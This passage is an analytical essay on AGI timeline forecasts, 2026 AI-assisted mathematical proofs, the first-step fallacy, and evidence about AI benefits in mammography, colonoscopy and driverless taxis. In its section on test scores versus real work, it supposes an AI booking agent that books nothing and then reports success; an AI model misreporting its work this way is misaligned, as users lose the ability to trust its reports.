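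The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is easier to check. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions.

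A system could meet this definition while failing at one task in ten in every office in the world, and those tasks might be why each office still needed people. The "humans in the cloud" definition leaves no such gap. But the panel's question also requires more than half the panelists to agree that AGI exists, which the other definition does not. Panelists forecast the year in which that will happen, so a long argument about whether a machine qualified would push the date back.

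### Forecasts and revisions

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *AI 2027* in April 2025. By that November, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for strong AGI (the date by which he thought it as likely as not to arrive) from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expected people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and considered strong AGI too far away to foresee or plan for.

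The *AI 2027* group reversed direction in 2026 and moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast a milestone that would come before general intelligence, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. One reason was that the length of software task AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, faster than he had assumed. A new Claude model also impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the task length AI would need to reach for this milestone from three years of human work to one. By August the group had moved its dates slightly earlier again.

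The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. A year before, the earliest of their median forecasts for "humans in the cloud", a similar milestone, was 2030.

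The biggest influence on this revision was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, made less than three months earlier, implied less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is, and Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish where the model had failed. The forecasters deserve credit for moving their dates in both directions as evidence came in, but forecasts that have moved by years twice in nineteen months should have wide margins of error.

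Narayanan has kept to his view. In a July conference talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argued that the normal-technology account holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, called some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on both technical and economic grounds. He made both statements before the most striking mathematical result of the year.

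| Who | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | November 2025 | "Humans in the cloud" | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | November 2025 | "Humans in the cloud" | No date, but people still better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 |
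| The *AI 2027* group | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's experts were less certain than a single date suggests. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, they gave a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance they assigned to AGI before 2100 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The remaining 40% is split about evenly between AGI arriving from 2065 to 2100 and AGI arriving later or never. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers. The superforecasters' median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

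Someone who doesn't know which forecasters to believe still cannot treat an early arrival as negligible. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that Lifland and colleagues are about right, and uses the bottom of their range, 35%. That alone gives a 7% chance (0.2 × 0.35) of AI better than top experts at nearly everything before 2028, even if she believes that general intelligence is most likely decades away.

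### How well earlier forecasts have done

Recent experience favours those who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over about eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, and experts had somewhat underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. The finding supports Todd's own position, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but his forecasts had also been too slow. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September.

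*AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario, instead predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Progress has still been faster than nearly everybody else expected.

A year of AI progress is weaker evidence about when general intelligence will arrive than it looks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's events about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when general intelligence will follow.

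### The mathematics of 2026

The two groups in Asterisk both thought that in early 2029 the world would probably still look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science". The *AI 2027* group only barely agreed, since its own dates were not much later.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. Those points control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simplified version, in which the number of primes up to n differs from what a simple random model predicts by at most about the square root of n, apart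 from a slowly growing factor. When n is a trillion, this limits the error to something on the scale of a million, in a count of about 38 billion primes.

Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified the proof after checking four things:

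- experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library;
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors;
- two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement;
- several proof checkers, some of them by outsiders and in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

People don't yet understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, successfully checked all 175,187 files himself and is drafting a guide for human readers. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

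*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes earlier results from OpenAI. In May, one of the company's models settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the Millennium problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once.

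Hardly anyone had foreseen this. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI specialists, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

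Whether the shared expectation about 2029 has already failed depends partly on what "independently" means. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report on two ways of working. Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude repeatedly over months, so his result shows what a mathematician and a model can do together. OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each. (*Quanta* reports 377 results, and Williams counts 706.) People chose those problems, but a supervisor who gives a student a problem and gets back a proof would normally say the student solved it independently.

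The expectation proved wrong for mathematics more than two years early. It may still hold for sciences that depend on experiments. A biologist with an idea about a disease must grow cells and wait, because no program can verify the idea overnight.

### Test scores and real work

In *Asterisk*, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team both distinguished passing tests from doing jobs. Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might outscore human experts on all the benchmarks, or standard tests, that the leading companies were reporting when they wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that these tests measure what people take them to measure. A model can fix every software fault in a benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer, who also has to find out what customers want. The *AI 2027* team agreed that there was a gap between test scores and job performance but thought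 it was smaller. They regarded some tests of AI research skills as important evidence about how soon AI could do AI research.

In mathematics, the gap between solving benchmark problems, which have known answers, and solving open problems turned out to be small. Todd had expected a larger gap because open problems may need new ideas. Scores on the FrontierMath benchmark rose, and within months AI was solving problems that nobody had solved before. This is the best evidence so far that high benchmark scores can lead to real ability.

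But mathematics has an unusual advantage because a computer can check a finished proof. If a model makes a thousand bad attempts and one good one, the proof checker Lean rejects the bad ones and nobody is harmed. Models still produce convincing mistakes, but the checker catches them. Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted so far, while several without one have.

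Most work has no such checker. The example in Asterisk is "book me a flight to Paris". Nobody in either camp would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't do this reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book London by mistake. An AI system might get lost on the page, book nothing, and then report that it had succeeded. Such a system could be useful wherever a person can easily check the result, but unfit for work in which a rare mistake kills someone.

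A common measure of AI ability shows how often such failures could occur. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In May 2026 the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about what the expert panel had expected for the end of the year. At an 80% success rate, one attempt in five fails. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row and the failures are unrelated, the model completes all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

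Real use has nevertheless grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers would not spend that much on AI just because it did well on tests. Todd also found that AI has had no large effect yet on total economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Large revenues without a visible effect on employment are consistent both with AI doing many parts of people's jobs but few whole jobs, and with the early stages of something much bigger.

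Williams describes the possibility that the skill needed for the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods to extend to anything people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. Both could be right, because a proof is much easier to test than a wedding plan. The disagreement would then be about how much of the world's work people can make testable.

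### The first-step fallacy

Even if AI gets better every year at a growing list of tasks, those improvements alone do not show that it is getting closer to general intelligence.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on how early success in machine translation misled researchers. They made considerable progress in the first year, and many of them felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, which arose because they had solved many problems quite easily. He said those problems were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. Over about ten years, five government agencies spent some $16 million on the research without getting a system that translated well.

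Bar-Hillel called this error the first-step fallacy. It is the assumption that the last step will be like the first, so that early success shows the whole journey is possible. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by continuing to walk. The comparison is apt because each step does bring the climber nearer the sky, and a graph of height against time would accurately show progress until the climber reached the top.

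Machine translation became good decades later, when programs learned from enormous collections of text. This was hardly a continuation of the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s, so the early steps did not lead to the goal even though it was reachable. The later success of a task that a sceptic called "impossible" therefore does not prove the sceptic wrong to doubt that the early methods would lead to it.

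Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, supplied Dreyfus with his main examples. In a talk in 1957 Simon announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
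- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Dreyfus found little progress toward this with two years to go. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. A geometry program won praise for a new proof about triangles with two equal sides, but Pappus had published that proof around AD 300. The program's creator, Herbert Gelernter, suggested in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers within three years, but this did not happen.

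None of Simon's four predictions came true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The prediction about theorems has now come true beyond anything Simon described, but the one about psychology never has. Simon was right that computers would achieve two of these things, but badly wrong about how long they would take. He and his colleagues gave a clear example of the first-step fallacy in 1958, when they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be needed.

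Dreyfus also made claims that failed. He thought that people play chess and understand language in ways that digital computers cannot imitate, such as through a background awareness of the whole board, and that real progress in those areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". But Deep Blue was an ordinary digital machine that examined enormous numbers of moves. Today's models learn from examples, so he may have been right that hand-written rules would not capture human understanding, but these models also run on digital computers.

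### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert of MIT answered Dreyfus in a long and furious memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Much of it concerns Dreyfus's competence and manners, and some of it is unfair, but Papert also separated three claims that Dreyfus had run together: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lies only a little way beyond what programs could already do.

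Papert thought it was useless to claim that computers had a limit unless somebody could say where it was. He pointed out that computers cannot draw a round square, but neither can people. When Dreyfus charged that the field had stagnated, Papert asked how to measure progress and how much of it would refute him, questions Dreyfus had not addressed. "There is no stagnation," Papert wrote, and chess was a good example. Dreyfus had written as if chess programs had not improved since a ten-year-old beat one, but a newer program beat Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press.

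Papert also compared AI with aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas the engineers of supersonic airliners worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who counted only finished aeroplanes might mistake this specialisation for a loss of momentum. Dreyfus tended to infer from the failure of one method that no method could work. He also drew conclusions about all computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do. This last criticism has held up very well, since much of AI's recent progress has come from larger computers.

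The reply shows that Dreyfus had not proved his case, but it doesn't prove the opposite. Better chess programs show that work on chess had not stagnated, but not that it would lead to general intelligence, and for the most part it did not. Deep Blue could not play draughts or translate Russian. The aviation comparison has a similar weakness, because aircraft engineers already knew that aeroplanes could fly.

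In 2012 Dreyfus went further and argued that there was no reason to think AI was even possible, and that if it isn't, talk of incremental progress toward it makes no sense. The second point is partly right, because anyone who reports progress toward general intelligence is assuming that it can be built.

But people often work toward a goal without knowing whether they can reach it, and they can still describe sensibly what they have achieved. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is that all the relevant zeros of Riemann's function lie on a certain line. Mathematicians had long known that none could be as far as 1/2 from it, and before Alpöge's announcement AI had shown that none is more than 3/8 away. That result would have been true and valuable even if the hypothesis had turned out to be false, so it could be cautiously reported as a 3/8 bound without any opinion about the hypothesis. Whether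 it was also a step toward a proof depended on facts that nobody knew at the time, including whether any method could reduce the 3/8 to zero.

General intelligence also differs from the sky in that it exists, since people have it. Dreyfus himself wrote in 1965 that the human brain was the only existing prototype of the kind of computer that AI would need. Showing that engineers can never build anything with the same abilities would take more than the failure of early programs. His criticism then reduces to Bar-Hillel's more modest point that success with the easier parts of a problem is poor evidence about the harder parts.

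### Telling a route from a hill

We can't tell from a rising score whether small steps are leading to general intelligence, because the score would rise either way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, ran into this difficulty with METR's measure of task length. They had used it to forecast when AI could replace a company's software engineers, but nobody knows how long the tasks would have to be for that, and they said it was unclear whether any finite length would be enough. They have since turned to measures closer to the goal, such as how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

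Bar-Hillel's diagnosis suggests a better test. If small steps lead to general intelligence, researchers will start to solve the parts of the problem that people identified as hard at the outset. If they don't, those parts will stay unsolved while researchers solve the easy ones. People have to list the hard parts beforehand, since otherwise they can decide after each success that the task was easy all along, or after each failure that it never mattered.

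The Riemann hypothesis does well on this test. Yudkowsky pointed out that after earlier results, one could reasonably wonder whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to suit it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Bar-Hillel's complaint that machines had solved only the simplest problems no longer applies within mathematics.

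The hard parts of general intelligence are different. The definition in Asterisk names learning on the job, adapting to new situations, working alone and coordinating with others. People could observe progress on each. An AI system might start an unfamiliar office job, with no special preparation by its makers, and be as good as an experienced employee after six months. Its rate of serious mistakes on everyday errands might fall to that of a careful person. Firms might stop hiring people to supervise it because the supervisors no longer found anything to correct. If small steps were not leading to general intelligence, AI systems would instead get excellent results on tasks where a computer can check the answer but keep failing in the same ways, year after year, on other tasks.

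The 2026 record contains strong evidence on mathematics and much less on this second list. It does include one encouraging sign for people who believe small steps can lead to general intelligence. Deep Blue's makers built it for chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing and programming. When one system becomes good at several things, it is harder to argue that each success is unrelated to the others. It would be harder still if the system learned a new trade that nobody had trained it for.

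Both camps have, to some extent, committed to predictions that could prove them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in Asterisk that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the near term if 2027 and 2028 pass without a deliberate slowdown and companies still need their human researchers. Neither test gives a result until the matter is settled. The two groups have been trying to devise measurements that would separate their views sooner, and these would have to cover the kind of observations described above.

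Present evidence doesn't justify confidence in either answer. The 76% of AAAI's respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI answered before AI had solved any of these problems, and anyone who was sure in 2024 that language models would not lead to general intelligence should be much less sure now. But concluding from the Riemann proof that general intelligence is close means extrapolating from mathematics, the part of intellectual work in which mistakes are easiest to catch.

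### Which projects need the steps to connect

The stroke team doesn't need to settle these questions. If its software gets patients treated sooner, the benefit is the same whether the program is a step toward general intelligence or a dead end that engineers abandon in ten years. The 1980s expert systems that worked well in their narrow domains were useful to the firms that bought them, even though AI as a whole later went in another direction. How far off general intelligence is does still affect how long the software stays useful.

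Supporters who justify a project as a step toward general intelligence need evidence beyond the project's own success. Suppose a laboratory builds a program that plays a difficult strategy game, and the game itself is worth little to anyone. Winning is only a first step, so the program's supporters have to show that the skill carries over to other tasks, or that the method still works on less tidy problems. They should also say in advance which result would persuade them that the approach will not lead to general intelligence.

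Many projects claim both to be useful now and to advance general intelligence, and their supporters can easily switch between these claims. When a trial finds that a medical program helps few patients, they may say that it was a step toward general intelligence, and when asked for evidence of that, they may point to the patients it helped. Each claim needs its own evidence. A funder paying for better stroke care should ask how many more patients recover, while one paying for progress toward general intelligence should ask what the program can now do that nobody built it to do.

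## What would show that AI work is beneficial and responsible

Anyone who claims that AI work is beneficial should be able to say what it is being compared with, who benefits, how the benefit is measured, and which harms have been subtracted. For example, a funder who asks how many more stroke patients recover needs a baseline for comparison. The question also leaves out everyone except patients, and recovery is only one of the things a hospital could measure.

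### Four questions about a benefit

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial of software much like the stroke team's. The program looked for blocked large arteries on scans and alerted the treatment team through a group-messaging system. Four stroke centres introduced it one after another, in random order. Doctors began removing clots about 11 minutes sooner with the program on.

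Usual practice was the right comparison, but the trial tested the program and the messaging together, so the messaging may account for some of the benefit. The 11-minute figure applies to 243 patients who had the procedure, and a separate check would be needed to find out whether other patients waited longer for their scans. The researchers measured time and did not design the trial to show whether fewer people ended up disabled. Any time doctors lost to false alerts would have to be subtracted from the benefit.

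The choice of measure can also determine who benefits. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program gave Black patients lower scores and passed over many who needed help. When the auditors simulated using a direct measure of illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program was accurate at what its makers had built it to do, so testing its accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

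### Green's argument that "good" is too vague

Ben Green, who studies the social effects of data science, thinks computer scientists rarely get to these questions. In the 2019 workshop paper *"Good" isn't good enough*, he argued that people in the field were enthusiastic about "social good" but said little about what it was. On TWIML's podcast *AI for Social Good*, he said their projects lacked a grounded definition of "good" and a "theory of change", an account of how the software is supposed to lead to a better society.

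Green thinks that without such a theory, computer scientists who pursue small technical reforms at every point behave like what programmers call a greedy algorithm, which takes whichever next step looks best and never reconsiders. To make 6 from as few coins as possible, with coins worth 1, 3 and 4, a greedy algorithm takes the 4 first, then needs two 1s, and so misses the better answer of two 3s.

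Suppose a city jails many people awaiting trial. A program that predicts more accurately who will miss a court date might get some of them released, and the city could count how many. But the program might also make officials more comfortable jailing the rest, even though the city could have sent everyone a text-message reminder and jailed hardly anyone. This possibility complicates the defense of AI work as incremental, since each step can be a real improvement and still lead away from a better solution.

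Defenders of near-term work can rightly reply that nobody needs a general theory of the good to find out whether a particular tool meets a particular goal. The city can test whether fewer people are in jail awaiting trial without an increase in missed court dates, and people with different politics may accept that goal. Somebody still has to choose the goal, and Green is right that this is a political decision which computer scientists should make openly.

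The reply is weaker on the theory of change, because a trial compares only the options it includes. If the city tests the program against its current practice, the program may do better, but nobody will learn how the text messages would have done. The city could include them as a third option, but a company that sells the program has little reason to pay for that.

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, argues in an interview for AI Now Institute's *AI for Good* (2026) that the phrase "AI for good" makes bad data, exploitative practices and weak evidence look attractive. Her criticism of the evidence is fair for many projects, but some AI tools have gone through trials as rigorous as those for a new drug.

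### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program sorted the examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those rated high-risk. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, but the radiologists made the decisions.

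The main question concerned interval cancers, which tend to be aggressive. These are cancers that screening does not find and that doctors then diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the answer in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The first row below comes from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez reports.

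| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% | No |

Out of every 1,000 cancers, screening with AI found 805 and ordinary screening found 738. False alarms were no more common with AI, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have been alike in other respects, and the difference in sensitivity very probably came from how radiologists read the scans. A cancer charity, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the research.

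The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the trial does not show that AI reduced it. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates work out at roughly 82 interval cancers against 93, a gap that chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it did, because the upper limit of the interval was an 18% rise. That result is useful because AI-supported reading takes so much less of radiologists' time.

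In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, nevertheless called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement. He was also encouraged that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the comparison group (75 against 89) and fewer at a more advanced tumour stage (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report those counts only as description, so the counts are weak evidence that AI catches dangerous tumours sooner.

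The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%, for the AI group and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%, for the other group. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If the extra cancers were all tumours that would otherwise have come to light within two years, the two differences would be about equal.

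Some of the gap may be chance. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would have come to light later than that, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer years early may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have troubled her, which doctors call overdiagnosis, means she gets treatment she didn't need. The trial cannot separate the two, and Sánchez points out that it did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

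Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute measure for deaths from breast cancer. If she is right, a clear fall in interval cancers would be a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the trial did not find one.

Other countries may not get the same result. Miranda Gómez notes that the researchers tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine, in one health service, with radiologists of moderate to high experience. They did not record race or ethnicity or assess whether the system was worth its cost. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared another system with the first of two human readers, and its results were less clear-cut. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first reader, but it recalled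 6.5% of the women for further tests, against 5.5%. That is about ten more women recalled per 1,000 for roughly two more cancers found.

Sweden has good reason to use the system it tested, which finds more cancers in less time without raising more false alarms. The system may well save lives, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

### Waymo's crash record

Evidence about driverless taxis is weaker because nobody randomly assigns miles to human or computer drivers. Waymo, the largest American operator, compares its crash rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%.

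Waymo chose the comparison and did the analysis, and it profits if the cars look safe. Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it had no data to adjust for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and half-asleep drivers, so the result does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive taxi driver.

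Waymo acknowledges that no comparison is perfect, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety got a similar result, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

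In Austin, the institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers in the study averaged about four crashes per million miles, or about two over that distance, so one crash more or less would change Waymo's Austin rate by about half.

The difference is large enough to make up for much of the weakness in the method. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers, the estimate for humans would have to be more than five times too high. If the difference had been only 12%, the adjustment for unreported crashes alone could have produced it. A randomised trial that finds a small effect can therefore leave more doubt than a non-randomised comparison that finds a large one.

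The institute could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish the miles they drive. It also had to sort crash reports by hand, which its paper *Rise of the machines* warns will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Waymo's good record is therefore no evidence about other companies' cars, and even that record will become harder for outsiders to check unless the government collects better data.

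### When doctors work without the tool again

A tool can help people while they use it but leave them worse at the job when they work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

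Budzyń and colleagues then studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine use, counting only the procedures in which the doctors worked without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

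Suppose both results held in the same hospital, so that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 14 percentage points when it was on, and past use of AI lowered the rate by 6 points when it was off. The hospital would still find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 30% of procedures. The patients harmed would be those whose doctors worked without it, for instance because the equipment had broken down.

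The software's mistakes can also lead doctors to make mistakes. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median reader found 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% with an AI system that had missed those same cancers. The researchers had deliberately included many such failures. The Swedish trial's totals already include any mistakes of this kind, so these mistakes do not cancel the trial's benefit. They are a reason for hospitals to keep checking after a trial ends, because if the software gets worse, the radiologists may too.

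### From one tool to "AI work"

None of these results could justify AI work as a whole, because each system needs its own evidence, just as each new medicine does. The mammography trial is good reason for optimism about similar tools, which point to something on an image that a trained person can check at a glance. It provides hardly any evidence about a company's next language model, which has different users and can fail in different ways.

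Even a very capable model may not help the people who use it. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the doctors who had access to it scored well below the model alone, which is still a good reason to test people and software together.

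The list of well-known successes probably also makes AI work look more beneficial than it is. Sánchez observes that researchers usually design trials to detect benefit and seldom to detect harm, so a lack of strong evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

Influential AI researchers have not usually claimed much social benefit for their work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and four colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and recorded which values the authors used to justify their work. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), citing an early version, reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. Only 15% connected the project to a social need, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

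Birhane argues in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), that even a technical value such as accuracy is not politically neutral. The program that chose patients by their past costs is a good example, because it was accurate about costs when it should have measured medical need.

The study is dated, since the most recent papers it covers are from 2019, before large language models became widespread. A paper on a general method may also lead to useful tools that its authors never mention. The finding therefore shows that the field's most cited papers seldom contain evidence of benefit, not that the research did no good.

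A later audit, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), covers more fields by having software classify the values in papers' abstracts. The team hopes to extend it to full papers and to test whether values vary with funding. Abstracts leave little room to discuss harms, so this method is a poor way to find out whether researchers now think about them more.

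### Collingridge's dilemma and responsible innovation

A hospital can measure a tool's benefits after people start using it, but by then it may be too late to avoid some of the harms. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), arguing that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do.

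The Polish centres may be an example. Before they introduced AI, they could easily have declined it, but nobody knew how it would affect the doctors' skills. If those skills fade, switching the AI off will mean worse care for a while. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out to be mistaken, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A hospital might follow his advice by having its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI every week, so that it can watch for a decline in their skills and still manage without the software.

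Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten turned similar concerns into a method in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). They divide responsible innovation into four parts, which the stroke team could apply as follows:

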